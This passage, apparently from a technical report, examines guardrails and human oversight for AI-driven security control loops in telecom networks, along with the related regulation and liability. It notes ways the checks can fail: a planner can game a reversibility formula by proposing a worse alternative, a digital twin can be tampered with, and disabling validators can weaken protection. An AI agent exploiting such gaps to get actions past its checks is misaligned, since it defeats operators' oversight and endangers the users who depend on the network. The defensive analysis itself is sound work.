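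Some weaknesses remained even in this small network. In one attack test, the new setting took full effect an average of 2.6 milliseconds after each approval, and a little attack traffic got through. There was too little traffic to trigger the spare-capacity test. The researchers left for later work how sensitive the results are to the chosen thresholds.

### Stricter checks for more important services

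The Oulu governor applies the same five tests to every request. In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, Sharma (2026), at the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes stricter checks for more dangerous actions. Each proposed action gets a score out of 21 based on how much of the network it affects, what it does, which service is at risk, how independently the planner works, how hard the action is to undo, and whether similar actions have come in quick succession.

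| Score | Check |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | None, but the system logs the action |
| 5 to 8 | The settings must be within a safe range |
| 9 to 12 | An independent program must agree |
| 13 or more | At least two of three independent programs must agree, or all three if the action affects an emergency slice |

In Sharma's example, an energy-saving program proposes switching off a radio cell that has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in its area. The action scores 1 for scope, 3 for the type of action, 6 for the emergency service, 2 for the planner's independence and 1 for the difficulty of undoing it. The total is 13, just enough to require approval from all three programs. One approves because the cell is idle, but the other two reject the action because of the emergency coverage, so the cell stays on.

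The example is persuasive, but it also shows how much the outcome depends on the exact thresholds. If the planner had been classed as supervised instead of autonomous, the score would have been 12, and a single program could have approved the action. If that program had been the one that checked only traffic, the emergency coverage would have been lost.

Sharma gives two conflicting rules for cases where too few independent checking programs are available. One falls back to the safe-range check, which automatically passes any action with no defined range. The other requires the system to refer the case to the operator. The second rule is safer because, under the first, an attacker could weaken the protection by disabling the checkers. Nobody has yet tested the design on a network.

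### Limits on how many users an action can affect

A limit on an action's scope works even when the diagnosis is wrong and the action looks reasonable. It would have helped in several of the outages in which automatic protection disconnected millions of people.

The best evidence that such limits are practical comes from Microsoft's Azure cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that diagnose and repair faults there. Before each action, the system checks which customers the action could affect, whether there is enough spare equipment to cover a failure, and whether other repairs under way could make matters worse. It blocks any action above a set limit and refers it to an engineer. If the agents fail too often with one kind of fault, they lose the authority to repair that kind on their own.

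Malik, who works on the network, reports that fewer than 5% of the repairs were unnecessary and that customers noticed none of these. No action affected more of the network than predicted. But he doesn't say how many repairs there were, and the repairs dealt with faults, not with attackers trying to provoke a bad response. Incidents that span several domains remain an unsolved problem for the system.

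The operator needs to limit the total number of devices blocked at one time, as well as the number blocked by each action. If a loop may block 200 devices every minute, and each block lasts ten minutes, new blocks will start before the old ones end, and 2,000 devices could be offline by the tenth minute.

Even then, the limit doesn't improve the choice of which devices to ban. In the example city, only about 8% of the vehicles flagged for the plain attack are attackers. A total limit of 200 bans would stop the loop early and prompt a review, but about 184 of the 200 banned vehicles would be innocent.

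### Trials in a digital twin

A digital twin is a software copy of a network that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. A loop can try a response in the twin first and measure the side effects. Hussain and colleagues also suggest using the twin to replay past incidents and find out what a different response would have done.

ETSI's ZSM group hosted a demonstration led by Telefónica on a testbed at the University of Murcia. According to ETSI's *ZSM PoC 15 Final Report* (2025), one twin predicted an attack in which internet servers flood a victim with replies it never requested. A second twin then tried three responses in order of severity. It first monitored the attack to measure its size, then limited the traffic at one router to one megabit per second. The software rated that limit insufficient, and the twin finally blocked the attacker's address.

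Starting with the mildest response is sensible, but the measure of success was questionable. The report treats the attack as contained because the router's traffic fell to zero packets per second, with "all the traffic" blocked on that connection. Disconnecting every legitimate user would produce the same result, so a trial like this should also measure how much legitimate traffic still gets through. The team tested in a controlled environment and left larger networks with several domains for later.

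Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, did measure side effects, though in a cloud application and not a mobile network. They caused five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and let a language model choose the repairs:

| Method | Healthy services harmed by the repair | Faults repaired within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts directly | 25.6% | 64.0% |
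| The model chooses from a fixed list of actions | 14.2% | 78.0% |
| Fixed list, trial in a twin and a final check | 5.2% | 87.4% |

The fixed list alone removed almost half the harm, which supports the Oulu approach of allowing only a few kinds of request. The twin and the final check removed much of the rest. They added about eight seconds per action and sent 35% of actions to a person.

The final check calculates how confident the system can be that it could undo the action:

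R = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r)

B is the harm the twin predicts, B_max is the worst harm it predicts for any action proposed in the same incident, and r is how easily engineers can reverse that type of action. The system acts alone if R is at least 0.6. As Cai and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, while the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%.

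The formula compares an action only with the alternatives, so a planner could get a bad action approved by proposing a much worse one beside it. For example, a restart has an r of 0.1. If it would do a third as much harm as the worst proposal, R is 0.7 and the restart goes ahead, even if it would still cause a serious outage. A fixed limit on B would prevent this.

A twin is also a reliable check only if it matches the real network. In *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network*, Costa, Zhou and Granelli (2025) reproduced the behaviour of a laboratory network with high accuracy, but an operator's network is much larger and changes constantly. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) warns that an attacker who tampers with the twin's input data could make it diverge from the real network, so that a dangerous action looks safe. Even an accurate twin doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis.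 Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their system can still carry out a harmless-looking action on the wrong service.

### Trials on a small group of users

Operators can also test a change on a few real users. Cloudflare adopted this approach for its settings after two outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the first disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes. The second affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that both followed changes meant to improve security or the detection of automated traffic, and that these changes spread around the world almost instantly.

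Cloudflare now releases most such changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something breaks. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the old one. The company expects that the change behind the first outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

A trial group has to be large enough to reveal harm. If a filter wrongly blocks one user in 100, a trial on 100 people has a 37% chance of affecting none of them. With 300 people, the chance falls to 5%. Rare but serious harm is harder to find. A filter might block emergency calls, for example, but probably nobody in the group will try to make one during a trial of a minute or two.

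Staged release may also be too slow for a security loop. Two stages of a minute each would delay full protection by two minutes, and by Nokia's figures 37% of attacks would be over by then. Staged release therefore suits new detection rules and filters for long attacks better than it suits a response to a sudden flood.

### Actions that expire or reverse themselves

In DOTS, the IETF's 2021 standard for asking another network to filter a denial-of-service attack, every request states how long it should last. The recommended time is an hour. The request lapses unless the sender renews it, so a network that crashes doesn't leave a filter running indefinitely. The receiving network can refuse a request to filter indefinitely. The standard gives the time in seconds rather than as an end date, which helps if one of the networks has the wrong date.

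Most floods last much less than an hour, though, so a mistaken filter could do harm long after the attack unless the sender withdraws it. Automatic renewal can also keep a car offline permanently if a detector flags its fast sending every time and the loop renews the ban after each alert. Each renewal should need new evidence, and a person should review the case after a few renewals.

Changes to router settings can have a similar timer. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how a router can apply a change provisionally. The router restores the old settings unless someone confirms the change within a set period, which is ten minutes by default. This is particularly useful if the change has locked out the engineers who would have to correct it.

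If a loop confirms its own change as soon as the command succeeds, the timer protects the operator against a lost connection but not against a bad decision. It would be better to confirm only after separate tests show that legitimate users can still connect and make emergency calls.

Rollback doesn't always work. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, it succeeded in 90% of attempts with the twin and final check, and in 55% when the model acted directly. Even when rollback restores the settings, users don't reconnect at once, because their phones have to register again.

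### When to release a quarantined user

A fixed expiry time may be too short or too long, depending on how long the attack lasts. *DDoS Attacks Mitigation in 5G-V2X Networks* (Bousalem, Sakka and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that moves a hijacked vehicle to a quarantine slice with very little radio capacity and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to release it.

The program observes the time between the start of one burst of attack traffic and the next, and chooses how long to hold the vehicle. Its reward is 1 / (|a − d| + 1), where a is the chosen time and d is how long the attack lasts. The reward is 1 for a perfect choice and 0.5 for an error of one second.

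In simulation, the method's average error was about 3.8 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for random choices. In a later test on a small 5G network with two robot cars, its average error was about 3% over ten bursts of attack traffic that lasted from about three to 14 seconds.

It is unclear how the program could be this accurate. The paper describes attack lengths in the simulation as random and evenly spread between 25 and 50 seconds. If each length was also independent of what came before, the best strategy would be to guess 37.5 seconds every time, which would give an average error of 6.25 seconds. Either the lengths followed a pattern or the program had information that the description leaves out. The same doubt applies to the robot cars, where the bursts also had random lengths.

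Another practical weakness is that the reward penalizes releasing an attacker a second early exactly as much as holding a harmless user a second too long, although the harm may be very different. The study also assumes that every quarantined vehicle was sending attack traffic. If a vehicle was quarantined by a false alarm, there is no attack whose end the program could predict.

A simpler method would be to release users gradually. The operator could move a car from quarantine to a low data rate, watch its traffic for a minute, and then restore full service. Innocent users would have a way out, and the loop would not have to predict anything, but a patient attacker could behave well for that minute.

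### Trust scores for parts of a network function

The trust scores in ETSI's study apply to a whole control loop, and a low score can lead to the loop's isolation. A newer proposal, *Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks* (Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki, 2026), scores each part of a network function separately, such as one of its connections or its configuration service. Each score is a weighted average of security measurements, such as the share of software with current updates. If one score is too low, the response applies only to that part, so a base station with a suspect configuration service could keep carrying calls.

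The system also compares the function's overall score with its recent average. If the two differ sharply, it repeats the assessment before acting. This could prevent a response to a faulty measurement, but it wouldn't catch an intruder who lowers the score slowly, because the average would fall too.

The moving threshold is the most doubtful feature. If a function's current and average scores are both too low, the system may lower the threshold so that an important function can keep running while engineers repair it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, the function consistently scores 0.55, and each adjustment lowers the threshold by 0.05. After three adjustments the threshold is also 0.55, and the function counts as trusted again although it hasn't improved. An operator may have good reason to keep a weak function running, but it should record that as a temporary exception and leave the threshold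 unchanged.

Cho and colleagues have not yet tested the framework. Until someone does, trust scores are more useful for deciding what to inspect than what to disconnect.

### Who sets the limits

Each of these checks depends on choices that software can't make by itself. Ahmad and colleagues leave the protected list and the time between changes to whoever deploys the governor. Sharma gives the operator control of the scores and thresholds, but requires staff to log in before changing them and keeps a record of each change. These controls make it harder for anyone to weaken a check unnoticed, but they don't ensure that the original choices are fair.

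A hospital with its own slice can negotiate a place on the protected list through its SSLA. An elderly person whose fall alarm uses an ordinary mobile subscription probably can't, and the operator may not even know what the device is for. Similarly, one of Cloudflare's staged release systems sends changes to customers on the free plan first, so they bear most of the risk of a faulty update. Ranking customers by what they pay is convenient, but it poorly predicts who would suffer most from losing a connection.

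The list can't include every device, because an attacker can use a protected device with less risk of containment. One compromise would be to protect functions instead of whole devices. A suspect fall alarm could keep its connection to the emergency centre and lose all other access. Hospitals, emergency services and others affected know best which connections they can't do without, so the operator should ask them before it writes the list.

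Thresholds are easier to set from evidence, which an operator can gather by running a new check for several weeks without enforcing it and comparing its decisions with what engineers did. Sharma recommends such a trial because small changes in the weights can move an action from one level of checking to another.

### Checks across several domains

Ahmad and colleagues list coordination between enforcement points as an open problem. One difficulty is that 1,000 base stations, each allowed to block 200 devices, could together disconnect 200,000.

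The operator could divide a total limit among the sites. With a limit of 200 blocked devices and 20 sites, each site could block ten on its own, and the total would stay within the limit even if the sites lost contact with each other. But an attack by 100 devices at one site would leave 90 of them unblocked. A shared counter would let that site use the other sites' unused share, as long as it could reach the counter. The operator can combine the two methods, with each site falling back to its own limit of ten if the connection fails.

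The protected list also has to identify the same devices in every domain. The core can recognise a patient monitor by its subscription, but a transport router can identify it only by its address, so an out-of-date list could make the router protect the wrong device. The end-to-end loop would have to send each domain the list in a form it can use, and each domain should not act on a list that is too old.

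DOTS offers a partial model for checking requests between companies. The receiving network must check that the addresses under attack belong to the company asking for help, so that a company can't use DOTS to interfere with traffic to somebody else's server. The receiving network also reports a conflict if the attack seems to come from addresses whose traffic it has a standing instruction to accept. These checks work well when a hospital's provider asks the receiving network to filter a flood of traffic to the hospital's booking server.

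These checks don't cover a request to disconnect another company's subscriber, such as a camera or a car. The company that receives the request can't easily verify the evidence, and the company that sent it may not know what else the device does. The receiver would therefore need to run the request through its own governor, protected list and limits, as it would a proposal from its own planner.

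## Human oversight and legal responsibility

Automatic checks can reject a dangerous action, but people still set the limits and are responsible for the result. An operator can have a person approve each action, stop an action under way, or review it afterwards. Each arrangement fails for a different reason, and the law doesn't clearly require any of them for a security loop.

### Before, during or after the action

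Engineers describe a person who must approve an action as "in the loop", and one who watches and can intervene as "on the loop".

| Arrangement | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The attack continues until the person decides | The evidence, the proposed action and who would lose service | To refuse the action or choose a milder one |
| Stop an action under way | The person has to notice the harm before it spreads | Live effects on users in every domain | To halt the loops and restore service |
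| Review afterwards | Hours or days, after any harm is done | A full record, including what happened to the users | To reconnect people and change the policy |

The person on the loop often cannot realistically stop an automated action in time, so in practice they mostly decide whether to reverse it afterwards. The vehicle testbed's whole response took under 13 seconds, so a supervisor would hardly have had time to read the notice before the ban took effect. AT&T's Protection Mode disconnected customers across the United States within three minutes of the original error.

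*6G* (Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Rakuten Mobile, points out that disabling an AI agent can't restore settings it has already changed across the network, so the operator needs a separate recovery procedure. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (NGMN Alliance, 2026), which presents the views of mobile operators, calls for kill switches that shut the agents down in an orderly way, protect the live network and save the logs.

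Human review after the fact suits actions that are small and easy to undo. Rakuten Mobile has a workflow for radio faults that works this way. Agents collect evidence, choose a repair and verify the result, and a person can then confirm or correct the recorded cause. Soldani and colleagues don't report how often people corrected the cause, which would be the most useful measure of whether the agents can be trusted to act before review.

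### The approval workload

In the example city, the detector raised 6,655 alerts for the disruptive Sybil attack. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 222 hours, or 28 eight-hour shifts. To finish within an hour, the operator would need 222 people working only on these alerts. At 75 minutes each, the average in Prophet Security's survey, the work would take more than 8,300 hours.

Even careful reviewers would approve many wrongful bans. If they judged 95% of the attackers and 95% of the innocent vehicles correctly, they would approve bans for about 87 of the 92 detected attackers and about 328 of the 6,563 innocent vehicles. Nearly four in five approved bans would be wrong.

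Delays also build up before a reviewer is fully busy. A person who takes two minutes per alert can handle μ = 30 an hour. If λ alerts an hour arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around the average, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from alert to decision:

W = 1/(μ − λ) hours

| Alerts per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 6 minutes |
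| 28 | 30 minutes |
| 29 | 1 hour |

At 30 or more, the queue grows without limit. A reviewer who is busy only two-thirds of the time would already miss most of the attacks in Nokia's report, because 78% of them end within five minutes.

An operator can reduce the number of decisions by grouping alerts. If 3,000 cameras of the same model contact the same malware server, one engineer could approve a single filter for all of them. That engineer can spend an hour on the evidence instead of two minutes, but a mistake then affects 3,000 customers.

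### What reviewers get wrong

False alarms slow analysts down. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, asked two groups to classify simulated security alarms as true or false. The false alarm rate was 50% for one group and 86% for the other. The 86% group's median precision was 47% lower, and its median time on the task was 40% longer. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

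The drop in precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. An analyst who correctly judged 80% of both true and false alarms would have a precision of 80% in the first group but only 39% in the second, because fewer of the alarms were real. The extra time matters more, because it lengthens the queue when the detector is performing worst.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with student volunteers in a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to report, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

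Network engineers have more training than these volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to them. But both errors are plausible in a security centre. A supervisor who expects the loop to raise the alarm may stop looking for attacks it misses, and an approver who has seen 50 sensible proposals may accept the next one without reading it.

The share of alerts that are real probably affects which mistake a reviewer is more likely to make. With the Sybil detector, a reviewer could reject everything and be right 98.6% of the time. With two independent detectors, precision is 88%, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 88% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is paying attention. An operator could test this by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows is wrong, with execution blocked, and recording how many reviewers reject it.

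### What ETSI requires

ETSI's 2021 closed-loop specification supports all three arrangements but makes very little of this compulsory. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Log the actions a loop takes | Shall |
| Let the operator configure how long to keep the logs | Should |
| Monitor decisions made by AI, to support audit trails | Should |
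| Control a loop while it runs, for example with pause points | Should |
| Detect abnormal states and notify someone authorised | Should |
| Let people approve or reject actions | Described as important, but not a numbered requirement |

The only firm requirement is to log actions. An operator could comply with a log that shows when a loop disconnected a camera but not the evidence for disconnecting it, the alternatives or who approved it. The requirement also sets no minimum period for keeping the log, so the record might be gone if a customer complains a month later.

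Pause points are the most useful tool for approval. As ETSI describes them, they work like this:

1. The designer chooses places in the loop where it can halt.
2. An authorised user enables one of these points.
3. When the loop reaches it, the loop halts that sequence of steps and notifies the user.
4. The user lets the loop continue or stops it. The user can also read and change the action plan.
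5. If the user has set a time limit and doesn't answer, the loop either continues or stops, depending on the configuration.

The kind of oversight a pause provides depends partly on where it comes in the loop. In ETSI's example, the loop pauses after analysis, so the user receives the finding before the loop has decided how to respond. Someone who has to approve a disconnection needs the pause to come after the decision stage, when there is a specific action to judge.

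The other setting determines whether the loop continues when nobody answers, which gives the person a veto, or stops, which makes their approval necessary. An operator could use both, for instance by letting a temporary speed limit start after 30 seconds without an answer but requiring approval for a disconnection.

However, ETSI's "authorised" user doesn't have to be human. Another program can enable the pause and release it, so a log of pauses doesn't prove that a person reviewed anything. ETSI also doesn't require systems to offer an immediate pause, and an immediate pause still takes effect only at the next pause point.

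### How autonomous networks are in 2026

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, rates network autonomy from 0 (manual operation) to 5 (full autonomy). It looks at five tasks: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), software handles the first four at Level 4, while people still share in setting the goal.

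A Level 4 rating applies to one job in one part of a network, not to a whole operator. By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators. Australia's NBN Co, for example, earned one for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals in its fixed wireless network. The system works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", but this description doesn't specify how often non-standard events occur or who takes over when they do.

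Surveys of whole operators give much lower ratings and disagree with each other:

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| TM Forum, March 2026 | 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall |
| IBM with TM Forum | The average level across network domains is 1.9, and 6% of operators report Level 4 |
| Accenture | 79% of operators are at Level 0 or 1 |

The TM Forum and Accenture figures come from Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, and the IBM figures come from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*. If 79% of operators were at Level 1 or below, their average level could not exceed 1.84 even if all the others had reached Level 5. The surveys must therefore have covered different companies or measured autonomy differently. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and is revising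 it.

### What operators let software do alone

Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving system is the clearest example of a loop that acts alone. Soldani and colleagues report that it may only switch off some of a 4G site's transmitting antennas and turn 5G cells off and on. It collects data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand and decides what to do with each cell. If performance falls, it reverses the change and waits. If an action keeps failing, it opens a ticket for an engineer and stops acting on that equipment.

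TM Forum scored this system at 4.0, but it validates the assessment method and supporting evidence, not the network's actual performance. The safeguards are a sensible model for containment, but they would be harder to apply there because routine measurements show a drop in a cell's performance, while a wrongly banned camera stops appearing in them.

T-Mobile gives its software a wider scope in emergencies. Its technology chief, John Saw, said the autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026, Fierce Network reports. No team could match that scale, but adjusting antennas to maintain service is less risky than disconnecting customers.

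Operators are more cautious about disruptive decisions. Deutsche Telekom is extending automation across its network but still requires human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*). Orange likewise leaves low-confidence decisions, and those affecting sensitive equipment, to an analyst. Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators in a sample tracked by the research firm TeckNexus had stopped using human reviewers for exceptional cases.

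The NGMN Alliance recommends granting authority step by step. A system would start under supervision and gain autonomy as measures such as the success of its changes and its false-positive rate improved. For a security loop, the operator should authorize each kind of action separately, so that a loop with a good record of applying speed limits isn't automatically allowed to isolate a site.

The tools for supervising automated security responses are still immature. The NGMN Alliance found that existing frameworks don't adequately cover how engineers receive escalations, check decisions or override them while a system is running. Without common interfaces, engineers might have to learn a different way to stop each supplier's control loops.

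### Proof of what an agent did

The central question in *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) is how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why it did it, or whether it stayed within its limits. TM Forum has taken up the same problem and urges operators to restrict agents' authority and verify their actions, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026).

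TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a project that divides the proof that an agent can be trusted into four parts. Identity establishes which agent is acting, policy limits what it may do, observability makes its behaviour visible, and evidence preserves a record of critical decisions. The team demonstrated the approach at a TM Forum event in June 2026. It says operators could bring agents into controlled use within hours, but does not report how many forbidden actions the controls stopped.

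Such a record would show that an approved agent sent a permitted command, but not that the command was right. A useful record would also need to include the measurements behind the decision.

Responses that cross domains make this harder. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* warns that no consistent trail of evidence survives when one agent hands a task to another. If the core's agent sends the radio network's agent a request to ban a car, the alert may be recorded in the core's log and the ban may be recorded in the radio network's log, with no reliable way to connect them. A simple first step would be to attach a shared case number to the alert and to every later request and command.

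### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, including public mobile networks. An automated response loop that can disconnect thousands of people appears to qualify as high-risk.

Most security loops probably don't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. One of the Act's recitals, introductory passages that guide how courts read the law, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components. According to another recital, the Act shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a fixed playbook may not count as AI.

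The word "solely" leaves some room for interpretation. A loop like MonB5G's, which only defends the core against floods, would fall under the exclusion. A system that bans hijacked vehicles to prevent crashes also protects people's safety, and one that handles both attacks and ordinary overloads has a second purpose. A recital isn't binding on its own, so a regulator or court could read the exclusion more narrowly than operators expect.

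The exclusion depends on a component's purpose rather than the harm it can do, so the Act could apply to a fire alarm controller in a data centre but not to security software that can disconnect a city's phones. A security loop that mistakenly cut off an ambulance service would still have a cybersecurity purpose.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act also requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a well-designed veto or stop procedure could comply.

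ETSI's pause points could help an operator meet this requirement, but they are not enough on their own. Nobody has effective control if a pause is limited to 30 seconds and 200 other alerts are waiting. According to Soldani and colleagues, logs may serve as evidence of oversight, but whether they are legally sufficient depends on the particular use.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for this category to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even after that date, a wrongly disconnected customer would gain little directly, because the Act's right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI does not cover critical infrastructure.

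Two older EU laws may help that customer more. The open internet rules let a provider block traffic to protect a network's security, but only where and for as long as necessary, which is a good legal reason for every block to have an expiry time. Data protection law lets a person object to some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them and ask for human intervention. Losing a phone connection might be a significant enough effect, though a brief speed limit probably would not be.

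### NIS2 and the United Kingdom

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to mobile operators whether or not they use AI. They must manage security risks with measures that cover incident handling, business continuity and supplier security. The directive doesn't require a person to approve automated responses, and it encourages the use of AI against cyberattacks. But a company's management must approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and managers can be liable for failures. A board that authorises an automated loop to disconnect customers should therefore know what limits the loop has.

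NIS2 can also apply to the loop's own mistakes, because its definition of an incident covers events that compromise the availability of a service, even without an attacker. If a mistaken block caused severe disruption, the operator would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. To meet the first deadline, it would quickly need to discover that its own defences had caused the outage. Member states must set the maximum fine for the largest and most critical companies at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

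Soldani and colleagues note that the United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and leaves AI mostly to sector regulators. Its telecoms security law, however, covers much of what NIS2 covers. The law's definition of a "security compromise" includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so a harmful automated response could count. Providers must take steps to prevent such compromises and limit their effects, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of relevant turnover.

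Under the British law, someone who suffers a loss because a provider broke its security duties can also sue for compensation, with Ofcom's consent. The provider can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable steps. A record of tested limits, working pause points and prompt review would be valuable evidence for that defence.

Regulation may encourage operators to prepare better. In *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, TM Forum researcher Rakhee Chachra links regulation with a "stronger AI risk posture" among operators. This is a correlation, and operators in strictly regulated countries may differ in other ways.

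### Who answers for a wrong block

Suppose the mobile operator's core reports an attack from an edge site that belongs to a cloud provider. The operator's automated loop sends the provider a request to filter one server. The provider's software shuts down the whole site instead, and a hospital loses its booking service because of an alert that later turns out to be false.

The hospital would normally turn first to the company it has a contract with. If that is the mobile operator, the operator can't escape responsibility just by showing that software made the decision. NGMN Alliance takes the same position and holds operators accountable for every action their agents initiate. The operator may then try to recover its costs from others, and the result would depend on their contracts, national law and what went wrong:

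| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sent a request based on weak evidence | The operator | The measurements and confidence score at the time |
| The provider shut down far more than the operator requested | The cloud provider | The request it received and the command it carried out |
| The software mistranslated a correct policy | The vendor, up to any limit in its contract | The software version, the policy and the resulting settings |
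| An intruder sent the request with stolen credentials | The company that failed to protect or check them | The login and authentication records |

In the example, two things went wrong, so the operator and the provider might share the cost. The provider could argue that it trusted a valid request, and the operator could argue that it never asked for a shutdown. A company that enforces requests automatically has a weaker argument if it doesn't first check them against its own limits.

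Vendors will usually try to cap their liability by contract. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product. They let individuals claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data caused by a defect, without having to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A person hurt because a defective control loop blocked an emergency call might have a claim under these rules, but a hospital couldn't use them to recover lost income.

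INSPIRE-5Gplus made liability one of its design goals. Pastor and Lefebvre (2022), in *INSPIRE-5Gplus: Vision on Security Beyond 5G*, describe a demonstration in which the system delivers evidence that it has enforced a security agreement, such as a promise to keep one slice isolated from others. A related tool monitors the security software and produces evidence that the code is running unaltered, in the right place and in the expected order.

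This would help settle some disputes in the table. If the cloud provider claimed its filter had run correctly, the operator could check. But the evidence shows only that a system carried out a measure, not that the measure was justified. And because the project assumed a single owner for all the domains, it didn't have to decide how separate companies would divide the blame.

Companies that let their loops send each other requests could agree on that division of responsibility in advance. Their contract could require the sender to include its evidence and confidence, make the receiver responsible for anything it does beyond the request, and require both to keep matching records for at least as long as customers can bring claims. It should also state who restores service while the cause is in dispute, because the hospital needs its booking system back long before the dispute is settled.
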